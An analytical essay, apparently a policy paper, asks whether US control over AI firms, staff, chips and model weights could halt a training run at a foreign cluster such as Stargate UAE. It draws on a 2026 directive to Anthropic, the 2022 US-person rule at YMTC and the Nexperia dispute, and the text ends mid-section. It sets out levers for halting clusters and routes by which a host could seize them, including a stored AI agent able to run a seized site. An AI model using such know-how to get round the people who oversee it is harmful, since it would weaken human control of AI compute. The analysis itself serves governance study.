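# Whether US control over AI firms, staff, chips and model weights makes the location of computing power secondary

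## What a halt order would have to stop, and who holds what

Frontier training, the making of the most capable AI models, takes place in data centers where thousands of specialized chips, linked into a cluster, work on one task for weeks or months. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. But American companies have begun building very large clusters abroad, the biggest of them in Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

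Washington might one day order the work at such a site to stop, for example because a model in training looked dangerous or because the United States had agreed on a pause with another government. Some people think the site's foreign location would hardly matter, since the companies, many of the staff, the trained models and the supply of chips are all within Washington's reach. Others think that in a crisis the outcome depends on who physically holds the site and whose law governs it.

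(Whether a president or a government department may lawfully give such an order is a separate dispute. Assume here that the order is valid. What remains is whether it would work.)

### What a training run needs, and why some of it is going abroad

The chips are accelerators, processors designed for AI arithmetic, and their leading designer is the American company Nvidia. In May 2025 the largest AI data center in the world reportedly had around 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, according to *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025). Companies were already planning sites with a million chips or more. Clusters of that size need gigawatts of electricity (one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor) and elaborate cooling.

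The machines also need an operator, the company whose staff schedule jobs, deal with failures and hold the administrator credentials, which are the logins used to set who may start or stop work. The operator may own neither the building nor the chips.

Training produces the model weights, a set of learned numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. A finished set takes up only a few terabytes, as Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025) point out in *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, published in the newsletter SemiAnalysis. The weights are therefore both the most valuable thing on the site and the easiest to carry away, while the cluster takes years to build and stays where it is.

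The usual explanation for building abroad is electricity. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, lists the obstacles at home: grid connections that can take years, slow permits, shortages of parts and skilled labor, and local opposition that has already led to county-level moratoriums. Gulf states offer cheap energy, permissive siting rules and sovereign wealth. Training is also easier to move abroad than most computing. Because no user is waiting for a response, it can be done wherever there is power, while a data center that answers users' questions benefits from being near them.

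*Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025), a *Foreign Policy* article by the same two Carnegie fellows, disputes the need for Gulf power and calls the energy worry overblown. It argues that much of the American shortage is regulatory and that, if it persists, companies could turn to Canada, Norway, Finland or Australia. Brookings concedes that the United States still connects new sites to power faster than most countries. Building in the Gulf may therefore be unnecessary, but companies and governments have chosen to do it, and construction is under way.

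### The campus in Abu Dhabi

President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, unveiled the UAE-US AI Campus on May 15, 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), describes 5 gigawatts of data centers on 10 square miles. Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing power, estimated that this could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. Zanon (2026) writes in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the finished campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

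Only part of this is settled. The first phase is a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, at a cost of about $30 billion, and its first 200 megawatts were due to come online in 2026. The rest will probably not stand on one site at all. After Iranian strikes on Gulf data centers in 2026, officials began planning to spread it across the country, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). (G42, the Emirati company that leads the project, told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.)

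The land is in the UAE and Emirati law governs it, whoever holds the title. G42 is paying for the buildings, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, so in a dispute between Washington and Abu Dhabi, G42 and the host state would be very nearly the same party.

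The electricity will come from nuclear, solar and gas plants. The UAE could cut it off at any time, as a critic of the deal observed in ChinaTalk, without needing access to the computer systems.

Two US companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will operate Stargate UAE, according to the partners' joint announcement (SoftBank, *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE*, 2025). The Commerce Department announced that the computing power on the wider campus is reserved for large US cloud companies and approved cloud providers.

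Ownership of the chips is less clear. Patel and colleagues describe a quota of 500,000 top Nvidia chips a year for the UAE, of which G42 would keep a fifth and American companies would get the rest. Some American companies are also importing chips for data centers of their own choosing. Microsoft, for example, obtained licenses in September 2025 to ship more than 60,000 to the country (Fortune, 2025). These figures cover the UAE as a whole, and the public accounts of Stargate UAE identify who builds and operates it but not who owns its chips.

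An operator can run a site with its own employees, with a local contractor, or largely from another continent, and it is unclear which mix OpenAI and Oracle have chosen. The mix probably matters, because American law binds American engineers personally wherever they work, while an Emirati electrician at the same site answers to an Emirati employer and the Emirati police.

OpenAI has also signed a series of agreements in Abu Dhabi, and Gulf funds were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*. OpenAI, which would have to carry out an American order at the site, may therefore have its hosts as investors.

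### Three kinds of nationality

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025), a paper from the University of Oxford and Aalto University, separates three levels of "compute sovereignty": how much AI computing power is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centers, and the nationality of the chipmakers. Whether a given country looked sovereign depended on the level. The study covered nine large cloud providers with about 70% of the world market. Of 225 cloud regions (groups of linked data centers), 132 had AI accelerators. These were in 33 countries, 24 of which had hardware fit for training, as ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports.

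Stargate UAE is in Abu Dhabi, so the territory is Emirati, while the chip maker is American. The scheme's middle level is based on who owns the data center. G42 owns the buildings, which makes the cluster Emirati at that level. If the level were based on who operates the data center, the cluster would count as American, because OpenAI and Oracle operate it.

Richardson and colleagues classified 775 data center projects outside the United States by the nationality of the operator, on the theory that a government can regulate computing abroad through the companies that run it. American companies operated only 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share by value was 56%. These figures are rough, because investment stands in for computing power, more than a third of the value had no identifiable operator, and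 the data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before the Gulf deals. Still, they suggest that Washington has some legal claim on a large part of the expensive data centers outside the United States.

The same researchers note that a legal claim does not amount to control. International law lets a state claim jurisdiction over what happens on its territory and over its own nationals, including companies, when they act abroad. At Stargate UAE, the UAE has a valid claim over the site and the United States has one over the operators. Which claim prevails depends, they write, on enforcement power, whether the company cooperates and existing international agreements. Sorting the parties at a cluster by nationality can therefore show who might give orders there, but not whom the people running it would obey.

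### Halt and takeover

"Control" is too loose a word for what Washington would want from such a site, because it covers two different achievements.

A *halt* means AI work under way at the site stops. A *takeover* means the host state becomes able to use the chips, the weights or the plant against the will of the owner or the owner's home government. Washington would want to be able to impose a halt and prevent a takeover, and a measure can achieve one without the other.

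If OpenAI and Oracle revoked every login at the cluster on Washington's orders, the training run would stop, as intended. But the accelerators would still be in G42's buildings, on Emirati power. If G42's engineers could wipe the machines, load their own software and start again, the halt order would have enabled the host to take over a cluster it did not previously control.

If Washington left the logins alone but refused all further chip licenses for the UAE, the run would continue for months, so the refusal would be useless as a halt. It may be a rather good deterrent to takeover, because the chips in a seized cluster would wear out and the state that took them could be denied licenses for replacements. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy note that AI chips last only three to five years before they need replacing, and they call the threat to cut off future licenses Washington's strongest tool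 for securing compliance.

"Working use" matters in the definition because a host that ends up with a hall of chips it cannot start has deprived the owner of them but has not taken them over. The host can also halt the machines itself at any time by cutting the power, but that doesn't give it working machines either.

Washington has four levers, or means of making work abroad stop:

- **Companies.** The government orders an American firm to stop operating, serving or supplying a site. The firm has headquarters, bank accounts and executives in the United States, so it has a great deal to lose by refusing.
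- **Staff.** The government forbids Americans to work at the site. This takes away skill, and it works only as far as the people who matter are American and the host cannot replace them.
- **Chips.** The government refuses new chips or spare parts. In principle it could also require chips that somebody can switch off from a distance, which would turn a slow lever into a fast one.
- **Weights.** The government has the company delete, withhold or lock the trained model, so that the host is left with hardware and nothing to run on it. If a copy has already leaked, this lever is gone, which is why the protection of weights at the Abu Dhabi campus matters so much.

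Washington would usually have to exercise its other forms of control through the companies. It has no engineers of its own at the site, so OpenAI would have to lock the weights and Nvidia would have to stop the shipments. These forms of control are therefore less independent than they look. If the American operator loses control of the site because its staff have left or its logins no longer work, the government may lose most of its fast options at once.

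### Four questions, and one order that worked

No government has yet tried to halt a frontier training run on another state's territory against that state's wishes. The evidence has to come from neighboring cases, such as factories, oil fields and aircraft where one government had the legal claim and another had the gate. Four questions make them comparable:

1. Who gave the order?
2. Who could carry it out on the spot?
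3. How long did it take to work?
4. What did the host keep?

A useful first case is the directive that the US government sent on June 12, 2026 to Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. It required Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic disagreed with the reasoning but complied, and concluded that it could do so only by switching both models off for everyone.

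The Commerce Department issued the order, which the government did not publish. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says the order most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce tell a company privately that some activity now needs a license. Commerce had often sent such letters to chip exporters, but it had never sent one this broad.

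Anthropic and the cloud companies that host its models could carry out the order without any foreign official's agreement. Amazon's cloud unit said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions" (LBC, 2026). Fortune (2026) dates the shutdown to late the same Friday, so the order took effect within hours. Commerce lifted the restrictions on June 30 (Miller, 2026).

The fourth question keeps this case from settling the matter. Foreign data centers lost the use of two models they had never owned, but kept their buildings, power and chips. No host state had invested billions of dollars or had a reason to resist, so the case doesn't show what happens when somebody at the site wants to keep the machines running. The order also applied to models the company was serving to customers, not to a training run. It is still good evidence that an American AI company will obey Washington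 quickly, even when it thinks Washington is wrong, and that one company can withdraw a model worldwide in an evening.

### The case for American leverage

The best-known defender of the 2025 Gulf deals is David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, who led the team that negotiated them. Critics feared that chips sold to the UAE would be smuggled to China. Sacks replied that AI servers are enormous machines and that an inspector could verify their presence by counting the racks. "I know that our Gulf state partners will honour our security agreement," he said in July 2025 (The National, 2025). *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'* (Combs, 2026) reports that in March 2026, with the UAE under Iranian attack, he added that Iran would hardly be bombing the country's data centers if they were serving China.

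Patel and colleagues expect most of the Gulf's new computing power to be held by American cloud companies, by firms closely linked to them such as G42, or by firms that supply them. The deals make both the UAE and Saudi Arabia more reliant on American hardware and software, provided that Washington enforces tight security. China cannot supply the Gulf instead, because Huawei, its leading chip maker, lacks the capacity to export AI chips in quantity. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* also presents the agreements as a way to tie the Gulf states to American technology.

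Sacks's points are not about halting a training run, but they can support a stronger claim that is. The operator is American and will obey a halt order, as Anthropic did. The chip maker is also American, and the host has no second supplier. A host that defied the order would be foolish, because it would get one aging cluster and lose every later generation of chips. On this view, the cluster's location affects little except the price of electricity.

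The weakest part of the argument is the one Sacks relied on most, that racks weighing two tons are hard to smuggle to China. This is true, but they are just as hard to bring back to the US. Counting them shows that they are still in Abu Dhabi, but in a dispute with Abu Dhabi, their being there is the problem. Patel and colleagues also acknowledge that someone with physical access to a chip can easily fake the location its software reports, so they want in-person inspections, which require the host's permission.

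### The case for possession

Shortly before the deals, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned in *Foreign Policy* that unlimited chip exports would leave the technology "at the whims of autocratic regimes" whose interests differ from America's. They compared this to US dependence on Middle Eastern oil, which the country spent half a century trying to escape, and argued that it should not take on another such dependence.

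Brookings identifies two problems with foreign data centers that could weaken a halt order. First, a data center abroad operates under local law, and the local government may have lawful powers to make a company disclose data or change its operations. The US could therefore order a company to stop while the UAE orders it to carry on, and the Emirati order would be valid where the machines are. Second, if a large share of American AI comes to rely on foreign sites, the host states gain leverage over American decisions that they could use in a diplomatic dispute, and moving out would be slow and expensive. Washington might then hesitate to give the order at all, which would leave much less evidence than a company disobeying it.

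The critic in ChinaTalk made the second point with a banking analogy: when a borrower owes enough, the default becomes the bank's problem. The critic asked who is being tied to whose technology.

People on this side concede several points to the other. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy agree that China had no better offer to make and that Washington could drive a hard bargain. They would have let American companies build some data centers with G42 if the largest operations stayed in the United States and Emirati firms got only enough chips to train models a generation behind the best. In their Carnegie commentary, they add that nationalizing data centers and pooling the chips "would not be straightforward", and that Washington has more tools where an American company is responsible for the site. Even then, they write, it is unsettled which country has ultimate authority over the AI systems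 inside. Brookings does not reject foreign hosting either, and asks which kinds of work can go to which countries and on what conditions.

So the two camps are closer on the facts than their slogans suggest. Both think that the operator's nationality matters and that withholding new chips is a powerful threat. They differ over timescale. The threat works over years, and a host country that cares about its chip supply in those years will probably give way. An emergency halt order has to work within hours or days, and cutting off future chips would not by itself stop machines that are already running. The outcome would depend almost entirely on whether the American operator could still shut the machines down, and keep them down, after the host government had told it not to.

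## Americans ordered out of Chinese chip plants in 2022

The US government has used its control over staff before, at factories it could not enter. On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued a rule that barred Americans from helping to make advanced chips in China unless they had a license. American engineers were leaving within a week, even though the Chinese government very much wanted the factories to keep running.

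The best-documented plant belongs to Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a state-owned company in Wuhan that makes NAND flash, a type of memory that keeps its data without power. Its machines came from a few foreign suppliers, including Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and ASML in the Netherlands. The suppliers often post their own engineers at a customer's plant to tune the process. A chip plant runs around the clock, so output falls whenever a machine is down.

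### A rule about people

Export controls normally apply to goods. If a machine is American, or contains enough American technology, it is "subject to" the US export regulations and BIS can require a license before anyone ships it. A Japanese machine without that technology falls outside the regulations, and so does the work of repairing it.

The 2022 rule closed this gap by restricting what Americans themselves could do. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that the new control would extend to services, and to foreign-made items outside the regulations, if they could help produce advanced chips. An American who repairs the Japanese machine in Wuhan therefore needs a license, even if the machine contains no American parts.

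The control sits in section 744.6 of the regulations, and it binds "US persons". Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022) lists who they are:

- any US citizen, permanent resident or protected individual (such as a refugee), wherever they are;
- any company organized under US law, including its foreign branches;
- anyone who is in the United States.

A Dutch engineer on assignment in Arizona is a US person only while in the United States, but a Chinese-born engineer with a green card is one even in Wuhan. A subsidiary incorporated abroad is not a US person, though its American employees are.

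These people need a license to "support" certain activities, and the term is broader for some activities than for others. For nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and some countries' military intelligence, it includes any job or service that the person knows may assist such work, according to the current text of *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. For chip plants, it covers only authorizing or making a delivery, or installing or servicing the equipment. Clerical work is exempt.

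BIS stretched its controls on support for weapons programs to cover work on memory chips. The existing controls mostly applied only to people who knew they were helping a weapons program. BIS argued that China mixes its civilian and military industries so thoroughly that an engineer can't tell whether their work helps the military, so it gave public notice that helping to make the most advanced chips could amount to supporting weapons, whatever the engineer knew. License applications faced a presumption of denial, except for plants in China owned by companies from the United States and certain friendly countries. BIS expected the main chip-plant provision to produce about five extra applications a year, so it can hardly have expected many people to apply and stay.

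### October 2022, day by day

The controls on machines took effect on Friday, October 7, and the control on people on Wednesday, October 12. TechCentral's *ASML tells US employees to stop working with customers in China* (2022) reported that an internal email circulating on social media that Wednesday told the Dutch company's US employees to stop serving customers in China. According to eeNews Europe's *Chip war turns to personnel*, the email covered citizens, green card holders and foreigners living in the United States, and it applied to every Chinese customer until ASML had worked out which plants the rule meant. ASML therefore applied the American order on its first day, and more widely than the order required. A company spokesperson confirmed to Koc (2022) that the email was genuine and called it a precaution.

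The same week, the American suppliers Applied Materials, KLA and Lam began to pull employees out of YMTC or prepared to, according to Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban*. KLA and Lam were withdrawing dozens of support staff and had paused upgrades of their machines there (SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker*, summarizing the *Wall Street Journal*). Outside YMTC, Lam told its US employees to stop serving Chinese customers altogether, while KLA stopped servicing only the lines that made advanced chips, according to S&P Global. Applied Materials expected to lose about $400 million of sales in one quarter.

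Chinese companies then began to act against their own American staff. Naura, a Chinese maker of chip machinery, told its American employees to stop development work, according to TelecomLead's *China’s YMTC asks US employees to leave due to chip export restrictions*. By October 24 the *Financial Times* had reported that YMTC was asking Americans in core technical posts to leave. Several had already left. A senior YMTC engineer said some of them had been key to the company's breakthroughs but their departure was unavoidable, according to Fudzilla (2022).

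YMTC's chief executive, Simon Yang, who holds a US passport, had stepped down to deputy chair before the rule came out, and some people suspected he had seen it coming. "You either give up your citizenship or quit your job," one person in the Chinese industry said in TechSpot's *Chinese chipmaker YMTC is asking American employees to leave the company*. There is no public record of how many people left YMTC or whether any gave up their US citizenship instead.

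BIS did not publish its clarifications until October 28, after YMTC had already asked its American employees to leave. Lawyers writing for JD Supra took the clarifications as a sign that the agency had not meant to target every American in the Chinese chip industry. Part of the effect therefore came from uncertainty about the rule, since few engineers will risk personal legal liability to find out what it covers.

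BIS did not need to send anyone to Wuhan or get Chinese officials to agree, because each engineer could comply by leaving the building. Some of the suppliers' staff left within five days, and the order affected YMTC's own employees in less than three weeks. YMTC kept the building, the machines, its Chinese staff and a stock of components. One of Bloomberg's sources thought those components could keep some lines running.

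### What YMTC made afterwards

The market research firm TrendForce warned in *If U.S. Intensifies Sanctions, Yangtze Memory's Efforts at Tech Catch Up* (2022) that further American sanctions might stall YMTC's progress, but YMTC continued to make progress.

YMTC's parent applied to list its shares in Shanghai in August 2026. According to a summary of the prospectus by the Chinese business site Caijing (财经网's *全球第三，中国第一！科创板又一巨型IPO获受理* (2026)), the company lost more than 19.1 billion yuan in 2023, then made 6.8 billion in 2024, 14.2 billion in 2025 and 33.4 billion in the first three months of 2026. The profits mostly follow memory prices, which slumped worldwide in 2023 and soared in 2026, so the figures probably don't show a company injured by US restrictions and then recovering.

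Volume is a better guide. In the second quarter of 2026, YMTC shipped 14% of the world's NAND, measured by storage capacity, and passed Japan's Kioxia to become the third-largest supplier, according to China Economic Review's *China’s YMTC takes place among global top three flash-memory suppliers* (2026). That was 22% more than a year earlier. Counterpoint, the research firm behind the 14% figure, later put the share for the same quarter at 16.5%, according to 권's *中 YMTC, IPO로 삼성·SK 추격 가속…낸드 출하량 세계 3위* (2026). YMTC ranked only fifth by revenue because it sells fewer of the expensive drives that data centers buy.

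The technology advanced too. NAND makers compete by stacking layers of memory cells, and YMTC went from 32 layers in 2018 to more than 200 in 2022, among the first companies in the world to do so. In August 2026 its output still had a more advanced mix of layers than the output of SK Hynix, the Korean company in second place (Li 2026, *China memory catch-up broadens*). CXMT, China's main maker of DRAM, the other big type of memory, was also advancing. Foreign-owned plants in China are weaker evidence, because Washington exempted some of them. Intel's memory plant in Dalian, for example, got a one-year authorization.

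The damage was limited, and there is no clean way to tell how much came from losing people and how much from losing machines. The two controls took effect within days of each other, and Washington put YMTC on a list of suspect buyers the same week. Even Bloomberg's sources could not say which measure had prompted the suppliers to withdraw. The two losses also overlap, because an engineer's skill is worth much less without the supplier's spare parts and software updates.

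Later events do help to separate them. In April 2024 the Biden administration was pressing the Netherlands to order companies to stop servicing machines that Chinese firms had bought before Dutch controls began that January, according to Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024). Washington would hardly have bothered if the departure of the Americans had ended the servicing. Eighteen months on, people who were not US persons were evidently doing at least some of it. Section 744.6 itself has since become looser. It now exempts individual Americans who work for a company based in the United States or in a group of mostly allied countries that includes the Netherlands. An American engineer at ASML is free to service a machine in Wuhan, as far as this section goes, while an American on YMTC's payroll still needs a license. (An American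 *company* is still bound, even though its American employees are not.)

Machines remained a problem for longer. Li (2026) reports in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* that advanced NAND production in China still depended on foreign equipment in November 2026. YMTC has worked around the shortage partly by making memory cells and their control circuits on separate wafers and then bonding them, which lets it add layers with machines it already owns. The prospectus also lists supply chains and foreign markets among the company's concerns. No one seems to cite a shortage of American engineers at YMTC, which had 4,704 research staff at the end of 2025, nearly a third of its workforce.

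The loss of staff most likely hurt the plants for months, and the loss of machines for years. Measuring the effect of the staff losses would require output figures for the winter of 2022–23.

### Success, or a push toward Chinese machines?

There is a good case that the rule worked. Companies in three countries obeyed it almost at once, including Chinese companies with strong reasons to oppose it, and enforcing it took very few US government resources. YMTC grew afterwards, but it might have grown more without the rule. In 2022 Apple was planning to use YMTC's chips, but it dropped the plan after the controls tightened (Fox Business' *Chinese chip maker fires all American workers*). Four years later, YMTC's five largest customers still accounted for more than half its revenue, and geopolitics kept it out of much of the foreign market, according to 华尔街见闻's *长存控股闯关IPO*.

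The opposing case starts with YMTC, which plans to buy as much as 70% of the equipment for its fourth factory from Chinese suppliers, a much larger share than in its existing plants (Wang, 2026, *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab*). Before October 2022, a Chinese plant could buy very good foreign machines, though not ASML's most advanced ones, with an engineer to support them, and had little reason to risk buying local ones. Afterwards, a local machine was often the only one it could be sure of getting, so Chinese toolmakers gained customers who would tolerate their early failures.

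Both cases seem to me-too-neat versions of the same history when each gives the rule all the credit.

China was already spending tens of billions of dollars on a domestic chip industry before the rule, so some of the replacement would have happened anyway. The ban on machines probably encouraged it more than the ban on staff did, since a plant that can't buy a foreign machine has no choice. But a foreign machine is also a poor purchase if its service engineers may be withdrawn suddenly.

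### What the rules cover at an AI cluster today

Under the regulations as of August 2026, an American would not need a US-person license to do ordinary commercial work on an OpenAI training run in Abu Dhabi.

The closest rule is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* of May 13, 2025. It warned US persons that they may need a license for any service or job that they know may assist AI training for a party headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, if they also know that the model is meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The statement applies wherever the computing cluster is, so it could cover an American in Abu Dhabi whose employer rents chips to a Chinese military contractor, but not one who trains OpenAI's own models, because OpenAI is based in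 San Francisco.

In July 2024, BIS proposed a wider control that would have covered Americans' support for foreign military users and intelligence services more generally (Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024)). Two years later, the regulations still did not include it.

For the UAE, the rules on people have become looser. A rule of July 10, 2026, Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, which mainly concerns access to chips, lifted the limits on Americans' support for missile work in the country. It also moved the UAE into the group of mostly allied countries whose companies can employ Americans without triggering the chip-plant control. Read together with section 744.6, this has an odd result: an American employee of an Emirati company can now service a Japanese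 machine at an advanced Chinese chip plant without the license that the same job required in June. (The exemption fails if a Chinese company owns most of the employer.)

Washington could tighten these controls quickly. Section 744.6 lets BIS notify US persons individually that an activity needs a license, and the notice can be oral if a written one follows within two working days. BIS would have to connect the training run to one of the listed weapons uses. Biological weapons look like the easiest choice because that provision applies worldwide. The link between a dangerous AI model and a weapon is also at least as direct as the one BIS drew from memory chips in 2022.

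### Who would have to leave, and who could replace them

There is no public headcount for a frontier training run, and no public breakdown by nationality of the people at Stargate UAE, but one can look at the jobs involved.

An order barring US persons from the work would affect remote staff more than technicians on site. The researchers and engineers who design a run, monitor it and decide what to do when it goes wrong can work from California. Anyone in the United States is a US person, whatever their passport, so the order would bind practically all of them. The technicians who replace failed parts and maintain the cooling have to be in Abu Dhabi. The order would not bind those who are Emirati, Indian or British, though it would still stop their work if they were employed by an American company that had to withdraw its service.

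That may be less of a weakness than it sounds, because YMTC ran its own plant and the Americans there were specialists within a large Chinese workforce. At Stargate UAE, Americans operate the site, while the host supplies buildings and power. Iran's oil industry in 1951, which British technicians ran until they left, may be a closer comparison. To continue OpenAI's training run, G42 would need the code, data, half-trained weights, logins and people who understood how they fit together, and it could not recruit such a team in a week.

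Wiping the machines and using them for less demanding work would be easier, and competent cloud engineers of any nationality could do it. In that case, withdrawing the Americans would have ended the frontier run but would not have prevented a takeover.

Withdrawing staff would not by itself end the run. Software restarts a job after many kinds of failure, and a cluster can keep computing for some time with nobody watching, much as YMTC's lines could run on their stockpiles. Somebody has to stop the job and secure the weights before the staff leave or lose their access. In October 2022, the companies stopped work first and asked their lawyers what the rule meant afterwards. If OpenAI reacted in the same way to a vaguely worded order, it might cut its engineers' connection to Abu Dhabi while the run was still going. A usable halt order would have to name the shutdown as the last task the staff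 are permitted to do.

Automating AI research would further weaken Washington's ability to disrupt a cluster by ordering staff to leave. If AI agents write the code, diagnose the faults and restart the jobs, the cluster needs fewer people and their departure does less damage. Section 744.6 would not cover an agent, which has no nationality, but it could cover the company that serves the agent. That company could withdraw the agent, as Anthropic withdrew its two models in June 2026. Washington would then be relying on its control of the weights instead of its control of the staff. This works only while the agent runs from somewhere the company controls. If the cluster stores a copy of an agent capable of running it, a host that seizes the site and can unlock the weights gets both the machines and the agent that can run them.

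## The Dutch order to Nexperia and its plant in China

The American engineers at YMTC could obey Washington by leaving. An order to a company is harder to carry out abroad, because the company has to get its staff there to comply. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government gave such an order to Nexperia, a chip maker in Nijmegen. Less than three weeks later, the managers of its Chinese operations told their staff they could ignore headquarters.

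Nexperia makes simple chips in enormous numbers, and carmakers depend on them. It has roughly 40% of the world market for transistors and diodes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China warns of fresh chip shortage as Nexperia dispute escalates again*. Its factories in Hamburg and Manchester make wafers, the silicon discs that carry the chips. Plants in Asia cut up the wafers, then package and test the chips. About 70% of shipments came from one of those plants, in the southern Chinese city of Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Wingtech, a Chinese company, has been Nexperia's majority owner since 2019.

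### Fifty days of the Dutch order

The minister of economic affairs gave parliament a timeline of the affair (Karremans 2025, *Beantwoording verzoek over tijdslijn*). On September 18 his ministry heard that money, technology and patents were leaving Nexperia for a foreign company controlled by its chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng. There were also advanced plans to close or shrink Nexperia's European sites once enough of these had been moved.

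The minister used the Goods Availability Act of 1952, which no minister had invoked before. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), his order barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, activities or personnel for a year. In a November letter to parliament (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025)), he insisted that the state had not taken over the company and could only block harmful decisions. Production at every plant in the world and all exports were allowed, and in fact required, to continue.

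On October 1, several Nexperia directors separately asked the Enterprise Chamber, the company-law division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, to intervene. The court suspended Zhang the next day. On October 7 it confirmed the suspension, appointed a director with a deciding vote and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator.

By then, China's commerce ministry had prohibited Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished products, according to Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025). The ministry issued the ban on October 4, four days after the Dutch government required exports to continue. Carmakers ran short of parts worth a few cents each, and Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico. The Dutch minister acknowledged that some of Nexperia's customers had halted production.

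The United States and China negotiated an end to the export ban. On November 1, they announced an agreement to resume the shipments, and China began granting exemptions. On November 19, the Dutch minister suspended his order, except for the requirement that Nexperia inform him when it moved equipment or knowledge between sites. The court's measures remained in force.

The order may well have worked in Europe. The minister believed that Europe would soon have lost Nexperia's factories without it, and they are still running. The order had much less effect in Dongguan, where the Chinese government could block the plant's exports and allow them again when it chose.

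### From Nijmegen to the factory floor

After October 7, the people running the parent company had the backing of a court ruling, a government order and nearly all the shareholder votes. The Chinese companies were still the parent's subsidiaries, but an instruction from Nijmegen had to go through several other people before it changed anything in Dongguan.

On October 18, Nexperia's Chinese unit published a letter telling its staff to keep following its instructions. The unit called itself an independent Chinese entity and pointed out that it paid their wages, according to China Economic Review's *Nexperia China tells employees to ignore orders from Dutch head office*. Rumors had been circulating for days that the head office in Nijmegen had stopped paying them, but an employee confirmed that the money had arrived on time, according to Caixin Global's *Wingtech's Nexperia China unit tells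 staff to ignore Dutch parent* (2025). A packaging technician in Dongguan therefore risked losing a salary by siding with headquarters, with little to gain from it.

The parent, Nexperia, might have withheld the money for wages if it had controlled the accounts. But the Chinese managers had opened new bank accounts without authorization and were directing customers to pay into them, according to Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025) of November 14. They had also refused to pay for wafers.

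Nexperia's headquarters in Nijmegen could not remove the Chinese unit's managers either. It dismissed John Chang, the head of sales, but the unit refused to carry out the dismissal, saying it violated Chinese company and labor law (3DTested's *Nexperia China snubs Dutch HQ amid spat that threatens automotive production*). By August 2026 Chang was the unit's chief executive.

In China, a company's official seal serves much the same purpose on contracts, bank forms and letters of dismissal as an authorized signature does elsewhere. The parent company in Nijmegen complained that someone had misappropriated the Chinese unit's seals. A Chinese company also has a legal representative, a person registered as entitled to act for it. According to the October letter, quoted in The Standard's *Nexperia tells Chinese staff to ignore orders from Dutch HQ*, staff could refuse any outside instruction that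 the legal representative had not authorized, even one sent through Outlook or Teams. The parent could still email staff in Dongguan, but it had no way to make them follow its instructions.

A parent company in Nexperia's position would normally go to court, which for a plant in Dongguan means a Chinese court. In August 2026 the Dongguan court froze assets worth 2.14 billion yuan at Wingtech's request, including Nexperia's shares in its Chinese subsidiaries. Those shares were the legal basis of Nexperia's claim to control the subsidiaries (Nexperia, 2026).

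Whether anyone on site would defy headquarters in Nijmegen depended on politics. In China, the managers had the ultimate owner on their side and a government that was furious with the Dutch. Nexperia's plants in Malaysia and the Philippines presumably also had local payrolls and local managers, but they kept working with headquarters throughout. Local control of the payroll, bank accounts and seals explains why the defiance in China succeeded once somebody tried it.

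### Cutting off the wafers, then the logins

Headquarters still controlled two things that Dongguan needed, European wafers and the group's computer systems, and it eventually cut off both.

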